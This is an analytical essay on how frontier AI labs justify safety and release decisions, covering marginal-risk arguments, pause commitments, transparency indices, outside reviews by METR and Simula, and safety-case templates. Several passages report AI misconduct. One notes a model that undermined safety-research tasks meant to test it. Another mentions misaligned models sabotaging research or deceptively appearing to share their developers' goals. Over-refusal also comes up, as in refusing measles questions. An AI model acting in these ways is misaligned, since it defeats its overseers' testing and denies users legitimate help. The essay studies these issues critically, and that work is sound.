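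Anthropic also says in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. These are real benefits of AI, but a reader would have to know how many of them another company's model could have provided before counting them in favour of Anthropic in particular.

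### Marginal risk

Labs can make the same adjustment to harms by arguing that their own model's marginal risk is low. The result can be bad if several companies use this argument at once.

Suppose five companies offer interchangeable models, and the chance of a disaster is 1% if at least one model is available and zero if none is. If one company withdraws its model, attackers use another, so the chance is still 1%. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk given the other four, even though the five models together add the whole 1%.

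The result is similar if the models aren't perfect substitutes. Suppose each has an independent 50% chance of a flaw that attackers need, and the 1% risk exists if at least one model has the flaw. With five models, the risk is (1 − 0.5^5) × 1%, or about 0.97%. With four, it is about 0.94%. Each company therefore adds only about 0.03 percentage points to the risk from the other four, and the five contributions sum to about 0.16 percentage points, a sixth of the true total.

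So a low marginal risk can be a good reason for one company not to withdraw alone, but it doesn't show that the industry is safe. It is also a strong reason for the five companies to seek an agreement or a law, since together they could remove the entire risk.

The marginal risk argument is weakest for the company in the lead. If the disaster has a 1% chance per year and one lab releases its model three months before anyone else, that lab adds about a quarter of a percentage point of risk. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic probably has the world's most capable models, Anthropic would have trouble relying on this argument.

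Anthropic deals with the problem better than most critics of the idea might expect. Its risk reports discuss both the risk its systems add and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. In the example with interchangeable models, the first figure would be zero and the second 1%, and a reader who saw both would understand the situation.

The current policy also requires more of Anthropic if it finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead. It must compare its models and protections with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These are sensible safeguards, because the marginal-risk argument is so convenient for the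 company. But Anthropic's own staff assess how high the risk is, so they largely control whether the extra requirements apply.

### When Anthropic would stop

The current policy commits Anthropic to delaying a model in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

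Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is when a promise would set Anthropic back the most and the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. In such a case, the strict protections now apply only if Anthropic chooses to adopt them, whereas under version 2.2 they would have applied unless it chose to lower them.

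Anthropic remains free to pause for other reasons, and says it would strongly consider doing so. It acted on this on 30 November 2026, when it announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Researchers will spend the delay on new protections, and Anthropic also called for the federal government to arrange pauses in AI training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

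The six-week pause is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never slow down once it had dropped the promise, though it was short and came after the stock market launch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". His statement includes a date, which is more than readers got with most of the measures discussed earlier. But outsiders can't check whether Amodei is satisfied. A published test for the new protections would have let them judge the decision to resume.

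A lab might reply that nobody can write a good test for a danger that is still changing. Anthropic's experience supports this. It revised the definition of its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, conceding that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". METR later judged it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk was low. A threshold can't settle the decision by itself if the company and a careful outside group can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

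### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have broadly similar policies. The comparison below uses OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, except for Google DeepMind's position on rivals, which comes from the February 2025 version.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the trust | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |
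| Grounds for going ahead | The benefits justify the risks | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | A safety case shows that the risk is at a manageable level |
| If rivals are less careful | It may go ahead without meeting its industry-wide recommendations | It may lower its safeguards, under conditions | It may not adopt all the protections |

OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards are the strictest of the three. It must confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and judge that its own change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. That last condition limits how far two companies can lower their safeguards in response to each other.

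The companies differ in a more basic way in how they justify going ahead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set a limit on risk, while Anthropic weighs risk against benefit. Under a limit, a company can release a nearly useless model if the safeguards are good enough, without explaining why the world needs it. OpenAI applied this standard to GPT-6 Astra. Weighing also has a drawback, because a company that believes its work is enormously valuable can use that belief to excuse almost any risk.

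A lab could set a limit on risk that no benefit can override, and require a comparison of benefits and risks for everything below it. Anthropic's early policy came fairly close to having such a limit, and its current policy includes the comparison.

All three companies leave the final decision to people inside the company or on its board, although most of the people a catastrophe would harm are outside it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a partial exception, because it must approve the outside reviewers. But Mowshowitz noted that the Trust hadn't used its power to request a review of the August report, and he thought it should at least do so next time.

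## What document surveys and outside reviews have found

The cases discussed so far are few and mostly well known. Several groups have examined AI companies' documents more systematically, usually by scoring them against a fixed list of items. Their results mainly show how much companies disclose. They also help with the second question, whether a measure should exist, only if some item gives credit for a company's reasons.

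### What model cards contain

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) analysed 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For each of 11 categories of information, they judged whether a card covered it in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. More than 90% of the cards included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% included a safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias and fairness, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand the model's inner workings.

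According to a caption in the paper, safety-critical categories are "often" below 50%, but interpretability is the only one below 50% among the safety percentages given in the text. The paper has stronger evidence for its finding that many cards mentioned safety evaluation, bias or limitations without describing them in any detail.

Mamirov and colleagues also built an automated scorecard and applied it to 50 models, including some from the leading labs. Software searched the web for information on each item, and three language models voted on whether that information was detailed, superficial or absent. This cost less than $3 in total. Safety evaluations make up 25% of the score, severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks 20%, and the description of safeguards 4%. The highest-scoring labs, including Anthropic and xAI, reached about 80%.

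### Two indices

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers collected the information for the other six.

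The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may be due to a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, says the new edition made several indicators harder to satisfy. IBM scored 95. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do as well as what they disclose. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The experts could weight the indicators in each area as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

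Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades use evidence up to 3 June, six days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so they don't reflect the hidden limit on AI-development help.

A company's standing depends heavily on the list. xAI is in the top group on the Atlas scorecard, tied for last in the transparency index, and failing in the safety index. All three results could be fair. The scorecard gives credit for public information on a set of mostly technical and safety topics, the transparency index also covers topics such as data suppliers and energy use, and the safety index depends on experts' opinions of the company's practices.

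### Whether the scores reward reasons

The table below shows the item in each scoring scheme that comes closest to each of the seven decision questions.

| Question | Transparency index | Safety index | Atlas scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Which risk each safeguard addresses | How the company identifies risks | Intended uses |
| Need | Tests of the model's risks | Trials of how much AI helps people do harm | Severe risks, such as weapons |
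| Expected effect | Measured effect of safeguards | Safety benchmark results | Results of jailbreak tests |
| Alternatives | None | None | None |
| Costs and who bears them | Money, energy and water used to build the model | Whether the model refuses appropriately | Refusals |
| Authority | A body that reviews the model before release | Who is responsible for risks and who oversees them | None |
| Reversal | Risk thresholds | Measurable thresholds that trigger a response | None |

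None of the three gives credit for comparing a measure with its alternatives. Most of the other items concern facts a lab would need to justify a decision, but a lab can supply them all without giving its reasons.

One item in the transparency index comes closer. A lab gets a point for disclosing an assessment of the benefits of deploying the model, although it doesn't have to compare those benefits with the risks. Earlier editions also covered how developers make release decisions. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues cover this through two items, one on the stages of a release and one on risk thresholds. They also replaced some older items on justifying the enforcement of usage policies and on appeals. One of the new items covers how often the company enforces its policy.

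A lab can therefore do well on these lists with a measure it never justified. Suppose it trains a model to refuse every question about measles symptoms. It could include the refusals in its list of safeguards, link them to a risk such as bad medical advice, report that they work 99% of the time, and publish the prompts and code for repeating the test. It could also name measles as a restricted topic. These disclosures would help it meet five of the transparency index's 100 indicators, though it would have to document its other safeguards to earn the points. Adding a page that explained why the refusals were worth the harm to parents would not change its score.

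This isn't a flaw in an index meant to measure transparency, but it would be a mistake to read a high score as evidence that a company makes good decisions. Disclosure also makes criticism possible. Simon Willison could object to Fable 5's hidden limit within a day because Anthropic had described it in the system card.

The safety index is harder to classify because its graders do judge some decisions. They criticised Anthropic's military work and its retreat from the promise to pause, and one complained that companies gave "no discussion of how risks are chosen". A grader who cares about missing reasons can lower a company's grade for leaving them out.

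But whether an expert agrees with a decision is different from whether the company justified it. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore its pause commitment, and one of its reviewers thought that dropping it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Williams and Freund of GovAI came to prefer an openly explained retreat to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. A panel that shared their view might have given Anthropic a better grade for the same documents. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, but a company could endorse that call with or without good reasons.

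The evidence graders receive may also encourage them to reward detail. For the July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute prepared a sheet on each company's safety tests, with notes such as "High level of detail" and "10+ evaluations reported". It also counted pages. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 had 122 pages, including 36 on severe risks, while the card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17. This information is reasonable to record about testing, but it would be little help to a grader who wanted to know why either company released its model.

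### Reading one card against others

A close reading can find problems that a checklist misses. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its report, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives judgements about transparency, verifiability and reporting, without scores.

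Simula's main criticism is that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because those results depend on internal tools, large computing budgets or model versions the public can't use. It found similar problems in the OpenAI and Google cards. It also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google did about competitors' results and about whether test questions had leaked into the training data, though Anthropic had stopped giving some details about those leaks.

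The problem extends well beyond these cards. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations, the published record lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. In addition, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers usually can't check a company's figure against anyone else's.

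Simula also thinks Anthropic presents some bad news too gently. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. Anthropic included this result in the card, but Simula says it is tucked beneath a reassuring headline.

Simula also found that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Anthropic had reported a record result against these attacks on an outside benchmark. Both results can be true if they come from different tests, but Simula's finding is a reason to be less confident that this protection is as well built as the record suggests.

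Simula comes closest to judging a decision when it discusses the hidden limit on AI-development help. It lists the limit among a few "reporting and governance choices" that seem specific to Anthropic, and objects that users weren't told. Anthropic had made the limit visible before Simula published its summary, but the summary doesn't mention the change or discuss whether Anthropic needed the limit.

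### METR's review of one risk estimate

METR examined a single argument in much more depth, with access to unpublished Anthropic material. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that section in May. It assessed how rigorous the analysis was and whether the information was adequate, and recommended ways to reduce risk.

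METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support the estimate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR had also found in earlier research that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarising the results.

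METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked, in its argument, the danger that could arise if a model sped up AI research substantially before it could automate all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but more evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was updated to account for changes Anthropic was expected to make, but it still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

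METR doesn't seem to reach this verdict automatically. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different risk from the same model, found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

Evidence that appeared after the release can't have been one of Anthropic's reasons for releasing the model, even if it supports the estimate. The company may have had better evidence that it didn't publish. But a member of the public who read the report in February had little reason to be as confident as Anthropic.

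Even a perfect risk estimate wouldn't settle whether to release a model, because the decision also depends on the benefits. Suppose reviewers confirm that a model adds a one-in-a-million chance per year of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If the model also brings $1 billion a year in benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, releasing it looks like a good decision. If a nearly identical model is already on sale and the new one adds only $1 million a year in benefits, releasing it looks like a bad decision, even though the risk is the same.

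An unsound estimate might be a reason to delay, to restrict access, or to go ahead while collecting better evidence, depending on the drawbacks of each option. METR reviewed the section on automated research, and Anthropic compares benefits and risks in another part of the report.

### Changing what reviewers check

Standardising how labs report their tests is one way to improve reviews. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, which developers can use as a checklist and others can use to judge existing reports.

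Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the researchers worked independently, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the remaining seven.

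Better reporting of this kind can affect a decision about whether a new model needs stronger safeguards than an earlier one. OpenAI's report gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, the same score of 59% on a virology test. But OpenAI had used an easier version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's makers used their recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

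One of the seven unmet criteria is that companies state what would prove their conclusions about the model wrong. Publishing this would be valuable, and it is close to stating what would reverse a decision. But a lab could meet all 28 criteria without explaining why it released the model, because the standard covers only the tests and their interpretation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts to verify companies' safety and security claims using non-public information. It explicitly includes how companies make safety decisions, and says auditors should be able to see governance records and interview staff. An auditor could then find out whether anyone had seriously considered delaying a launch, which a reader of the system card usually can't. The paper defines four levels of assurance, of which the first matches the best current practice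 and the top two aren't yet feasible.

Auditors would judge a lab against its own policies, the regulations that apply to it, and the industry's best practices. If none of these requires a lab to consider alternatives, a lab that never considered any could pass the audit. But Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to define their own criteria, so an auditor could add that requirement.

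Working from public documents takes fewer resources. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes scoring each safety claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, including the decision rule, who judged the evidence, and how the claim will be updated. It keeps the quality of the documentation separate from confidence in the evidence, so a clearly written claim based on secret data can score well on the first and poorly on the second. None of the eight categories covers benefits or alternatives.

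Samadi tests the method on OpenAI's promise, in its Preparedness Framework, to publish information about its safety assessments for major deployments, including its reasoning for the deployment decision. This is more than any of the scoring lists require, and a reviewer could check whether OpenAI does it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the thin reason that it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

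The most demanding kind of review would test each inference in a system card, asking whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether the assumptions are realistic, and whether something else could explain the results. METR did this when it pointed out that a model could speed up research before automating it.

The same method works on decisions. If a lab writes that its safeguards passed their tests and that it therefore released the model, a reviewer using a checklist would count two disclosures. A reviewer checking whether the conclusion follows would ask why releasing the model was better than waiting or restricting access, and the lab could then answer or admit that it hadn't considered the question.

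Such reviews take a lot of expert time, and they could discourage openness because a lab that publishes 300 pages gives critics far more to attack than one that publishes three. Reviewers could reduce this problem by noting with each criticism which rivals have disclosed nothing on the subject.

### The missing count

None of these studies estimates how often labs justify their decisions, though doing so wouldn't be especially hard. Researchers could list every measure in a year's worth of system cards and safeguard announcements, choose 100 at random, and have two people independently check the company's explanations of each one against the seven questions. They would also have to search launch posts and policies, where labs often give their reasons. With 100 measures, the margin of error for each percentage would be about 10 points.

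The six measures compared earlier can't replace a study like this. Even if they had been a random sample, finding a stated aim for all six would be compatible with labs stating one for only 54% of their measures.

The two people would sometimes disagree about whether a sentence counts as a reason, but similar work suggests that this is manageable. For *Evaluation Cards*, two reviewers sorted 730 recommendations from research papers into categories and agreed closely. Judging whether a lab has really considered an alternative is probably harder, so researchers should publish the disagreements along with the totals.

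A count of this kind would cover only published reasons. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a similar problem with its own index, since it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or has disclosed little about them. An auditor could check the lab's internal records for the reasons behind a few of the decisions that seemed unexplained.

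## How safety cases are built and which questions they force

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an argument that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, as distinct from a collection of useful information or a checklist of good practices. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise. A scoring list can record that a lab ran a test, but a safety case also has to explain why the test supports the lab's conclusion, so a reviewer can point to exactly where the reasoning fails.

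This makes the format useful for testing a lab's reasoning about risk. How much it helps in deciding whether to adopt a measure depends on the safety case's top-level claim, because the author only has to include what supports that claim.

### The parts of a safety case

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, provide a template for arguing that a model is too weak to add much to the danger of cyberattacks. Several of them worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The template has six kinds of part:

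1. The *top-level claim* is the statement that everything else supports. Here, it is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
2. The *context* sets out who can use the model and how. A model that anyone can download needs a more far-sighted case than one its developer can switch off.
3. *Sub-claims* divide the top-level claim into narrower statements, until each is specific enough to test.
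4. *Evidence* supports the narrowest claims. It may consist of test results, expert opinions or outside reviews.
5. The *argument* explains why the sub-claims or the evidence are enough to support the claim above them.
6. *Defeaters* are recorded reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the link between them.

The template first divides cyber risk into familiar and new kinds of attack. For the familiar kinds, the developer lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, the model helps a technical person who isn't a security expert match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer can't test this on a real power grid, so it uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player tries to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. The argument's lowest-level claim is then that the model scored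 no higher than an apprentice on a set of these exercises.

Each step down needs its own argument. Dividing a claim into parts works only if the list is complete, and replacing real attacks with exercises works only if the exercises are similar enough to the attacks. Goemans and colleagues record both assumptions as side-claims that need support. They also tell developers to start with the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. A possible defeater is that the testers gave the model worse tools than a real attacker would build for it.

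The emphasis on the link between evidence and claim goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday arguments in the 1950s. In his model, a person supports a *claim* with *data*, and a *warrant* is the general rule that justifies the step from the data to the claim. For example, the data might be that a model failed 50 hacking exercises, and the claim might be that it can't help attackers. The warrant is then that models that fail such exercises also fail against real systems. Toulmin also included *backing* for the warrant, a *qualifier* such as "probably", and a *rebuttal* for cases where the rule doesn't hold. System cards contain plenty of data and claims but often don't state the warrant, so readers have to supply it.

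Engineers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, building on Toulmin's model. GSN represents a safety case as a diagram in which claims appear as goals, evidence appears as "solutions", and a "strategy" is the explanation of how a goal follows from the ones below it (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022, *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*). Goemans and colleagues use a simpler notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is a stricter development of CAE. It requires authors to use only a few standard kinds of argument step and to search for defeaters until no remaining doubt could change the decision.

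In these notations, a missing link can hide a real gap in the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the cyber template supports one of its claims with evidence alone. The claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The evidence is that the developer will monitor for such attacks, revise the safety case if it finds any, and respond effectively. An author who had to write down the warrant would probably notice that monitoring may detect an attack only after it has done its damage.

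### Templates for frontier AI

Much of the work on frontier AI builds on a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, who describe four types of argument:

- *inability*, meaning that the model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards
- *control*, meaning that it couldn't do so with the existing safeguards
- *trustworthiness*, meaning that it could but wouldn't
- *deference*, meaning that AI advisers with a good record judge it to be safe

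In 2024 developers relied mainly on inability arguments, which Goemans and colleagues chose for their template because they are the simplest and best understood. Developers can no longer use them for the strongest models in cybersecurity. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for that risk, so a safety case for Astra would have to rest on its safeguards or its behaviour. Tests of inability are also becoming less informative elsewhere. Axios reported that in August Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

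*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) is closer to what a lab would need for the classifiers on Fable 5. In it, a hypothetical developer hires people to attack its safeguards and measures how much effort it takes to get past them. The developer then uses that figure to model how many would-be attackers the extra effort would deter. Unlike a catch rate alone, this connects the quality of the safeguard to the harm it is supposed to prevent.

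Buhl and colleagues focus more on how a company would use the finished safety case. The developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and the decision-makers receive both the case and the review. Buhl and colleagues also want the case to justify the lab's safety policy, not just show that the lab followed it. A lab that reported its model was below a capability threshold would also have to argue that models below the threshold are safe enough. Anthropic would therefore have had to defend the weapons thresholds it admitted it was unsure how to choose.

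Feakins and colleagues think the frontier templates start the safety case too late. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the evidence. In their view, a frontier safety case written after training mostly reports that the developer looked for problems and didn't find any. They want the case to begin before development and continue until the developer retires the system. Their sample argument covers two dangers, help with weapons of mass destruction and models that deceptively appear to share their developers' goals. For each, it includes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

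An earlier start would also help with the second question. Before training, a lab can still easily choose a smaller model or different training data, whereas in launch week the only alternatives may be to delay or restrict a finished product. But before training, nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do, so an early case would contain many guesses. A lab could reasonably write it in stages and replace the guesses with test results.

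### What an ordinary safety case makes a lab answer

To complete an ordinary safety case, a lab has to define what counts as safe, describe the setting, and produce evidence. OpenAI's statement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm would be the first line of a safety case, and a reviewer would ask what "sufficiently" means.

The definition can be precise. In one of Buhl and colleagues' sketches, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A developer couldn't confirm from experience that a model was below this threshold, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years of use without such an event. The developer would have to rely on a long chain of estimates instead. Goemans and colleagues use the vaguer phrase "no unacceptable cyber risk" because they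 don't think anyone can reliably assess a model against a numerical threshold yet. They accept that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

The description of the setting partly answers the question of what would reverse the decision. The same sketch allows for a year of expected improvements in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, and the developer has to prepare a new case if improvements go beyond that. The cyber template also includes a procedure for revising the case if new kinds of attack appear. Both are better than most of the launch documents discussed earlier, but they specify only when a release might become too dangerous, not when a safeguard might become unnecessary.

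An ordinary safety case can also partly address the question of authority. Safety engineers identify a "risk owner", the person or organisation that decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues apply this idea to AI developers. Naming the owner is useful because it lets people know whom to blame, but it doesn't establish that the owner should be allowed to accept the risk for everyone else.

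### How costs and alternatives drop out

In a safety case, a safeguard is a reason to believe a claim about risk, so its success rate is important and most of its drawbacks are irrelevant. In the earlier worked example, the strict safeguard always makes for a stronger safety case than the milder one because it catches more harmful requests. A lab could therefore write a flawless safety case for the strict safeguard even when the milder one is the better choice, as it was when harmful requests were rare and each catch prevented only a moderate amount of harm.

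A classifier that blocked every request would support the top-level claim even better. No sensible lab would use it, but the reason for rejecting it would have to come from outside the safety case.

A safety case does consider a safeguard's side effects if they are dangerous themselves. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite system that detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. One hazard is missing a fire, so the system has to detect 95% of the active fires in its images. Another is reporting a fire that doesn't exist, which could send crews away from a real one, so the system can't raise more false alarms than an existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. In a safety case for Fable 5, a wrongly blocked question about a poisoned child could count as a hazard in the same way, but a programmer's wasted afternoon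 could not.

Safety cases can also involve comparing a system with some alternatives. Under a principle in British safety regulation, the owner of a risk must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reductions would cost far more than they were worth. An author who applies this principle has to consider safer, more expensive versions of the system, but doesn't have to consider milder safeguards.

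Safety cases usually leave out the system's benefits as well. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that how much risk is acceptable depends partly on the benefits, but they presume that somebody has already settled this, so "benefits are not considered in the analysis". This is sensible if someone, such as a regulator with a published standard, has weighed the risks against the benefits. When a lab sets its own standard and then writes a safety case to show that it has met it, the lab may never have done that weighing.

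### York's ethics arguments

Porter and colleagues at York propose that the main claim of a safety case should be that using a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting is ethically acceptable, rather than that the system is acceptably safe. They define this as meaning that the people it affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it", so the case can succeed even if someone objects unreasonably.

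They illustrate the method with an imaginary driverless taxi service around a city's main railway station. The method starts with a list of the affected groups, such as passengers, pedestrians, local residents, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. Three separate arguments, each of which produces a table, then cover the benefits to each group, the risks that remain for each, and any limits on each group's control over their own lives.

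A fourth argument, on justice, directly supports the top-level claim. Here the author compares the three tables and has to show that the overall distribution is fair, including that no group takes on risk without any benefit, that the taxis don't entrench existing inequalities, and that any trade-offs are justified. If the taxis made travel cheaper for commuters but more dangerous for residents who never used them, the tables would show the problem even if total accidents fell.

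The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument connects this method to ordinary safety cases. Habli and colleagues put the ethics argument at the top, safety arguments for whole systems below it, and safety arguments for individual AI models at the bottom. A test of whether a model resists jailbreaks would then support a claim about the system's safety, and that claim would be one of several reasons to think using the system is acceptable.

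| Question | Ordinary safety case | York's ethics argument |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The system's purpose, taken as given | The purpose, taken as given, with its benefits |
| Need | The dangers that call for a safeguard | The same |
| Expected effect | On risk | On risk, benefits and people's autonomy |
| Alternatives | Mainly safer versions | No separate argument |
| Costs and who bears them | Only dangers | Risks and lost autonomy for each group |
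| Authority | Who accepts the remaining risk | Affected people help to build the case |
| Reversal | When the system would become too dangerous | The same |

The York formats address costs much better than they address alternatives. An author could complete all the arguments without considering alternatives, though a careful one might include them because they affect whether an objection is reasonable. For example, a resident has a stronger objection to driverless taxis if a bus could carry the same passengers with less risk.

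The authors also leave the question of responsibility to a separate argument, and they admit that principles alone won't guarantee ethical systems. One critic they cite, Munn, considers ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated from engineering practice, and toothless. They reply reasonably that their method puts abstract principles to a specific use, and that regulators could enforce it. But their taxi service example is hypothetical, so it shows only that someone can fill in the format. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote all three York papers discussed here, including the one criticising frontier safety cases, so they don't independently support one another.

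An ethics argument depends on a specific purpose and setting, so it would be difficult to make one for Fable 5, which people use for almost everything. A single safeguard is a better fit because its purpose is narrower and the groups it affects are easier to list.

### The Fable 5 limit in two branches

The limit on AI-development help shows how much a safety case's top-level claim matters. Suppose Anthropic had written an ordinary safety case for the visible version of the limit, using only what it had published by the end of June 2026. The top-level claim might be that, with the limit in place, Fable 5 doesn't create unacceptable risk by speeding up AI development at other companies. The context would be general release through Anthropic's apps and API.

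| Sub-claim | What public documents supply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI development elsewhere is dangerous | Arguments on both sides and no firm conclusion | Partly filled |
| Fable 5 would help developers much more than other available models | Two sets of test results that Anthropic didn't connect to the limit | Partly filled |
| The limit catches most requests for this help | No catch rate | Empty |
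| Developers can't easily get around it | No results from attempts to do so | Empty |
| The fallback model, Opus 4.8, is much less useful | An average training speedup about half that of Mythos 5 | Partly filled |
| The remaining acceleration is acceptable | No definition of acceptable | Empty |

The third column is a judgement, and another reader might move a row up or down. Writing the case would still have helped Anthropic by exposing the lack of a definition, and the company could probably have filled the two rows about performance from its own tests. A reviewer could also have added a defeater to the row on Opus 4.8, since a developer who prompts the model to keep going might lose less than average.

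But this case would have favoured the hidden limit over the visible one. Hiding the limit makes it harder to get around, which supports the fourth sub-claim and weakens none of the others. The argument doesn't address the complaint that the hidden limit deceived customers. Extending the limit to all programming questions would also have strengthened the case.

Anthropic could fix this by putting a broader claim at the top, that it was right to offer Fable 5 with this limit. The safety case would become the first branch under that claim. The second branch would support the claim that adopting the limit was better than the alternatives, including having no limit.

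| Question | Sub-claim | What public documents supply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | The purpose is important enough to restrict customers | Several purposes, which call for different limits | Filled |
| Need | Without the limit, Fable 5 would give other developers dangerous help | The same test results as in the first branch | Partly filled |
| Expected effect | The limit slows the developers it should slow | A claim that it moderately reduces the risk of a misaligned model sabotaging rivals' research | Partly filled |
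| Alternatives | No milder measure would work as well | Reasons for the hidden and visible versions, but nothing on vetted access or no limit | Partly filled |
| Costs and who bears them | The limit is worth what users lose, and treats them honestly | An estimate of traffic for the abandoned version, and an apology for the secrecy | Partly filled |
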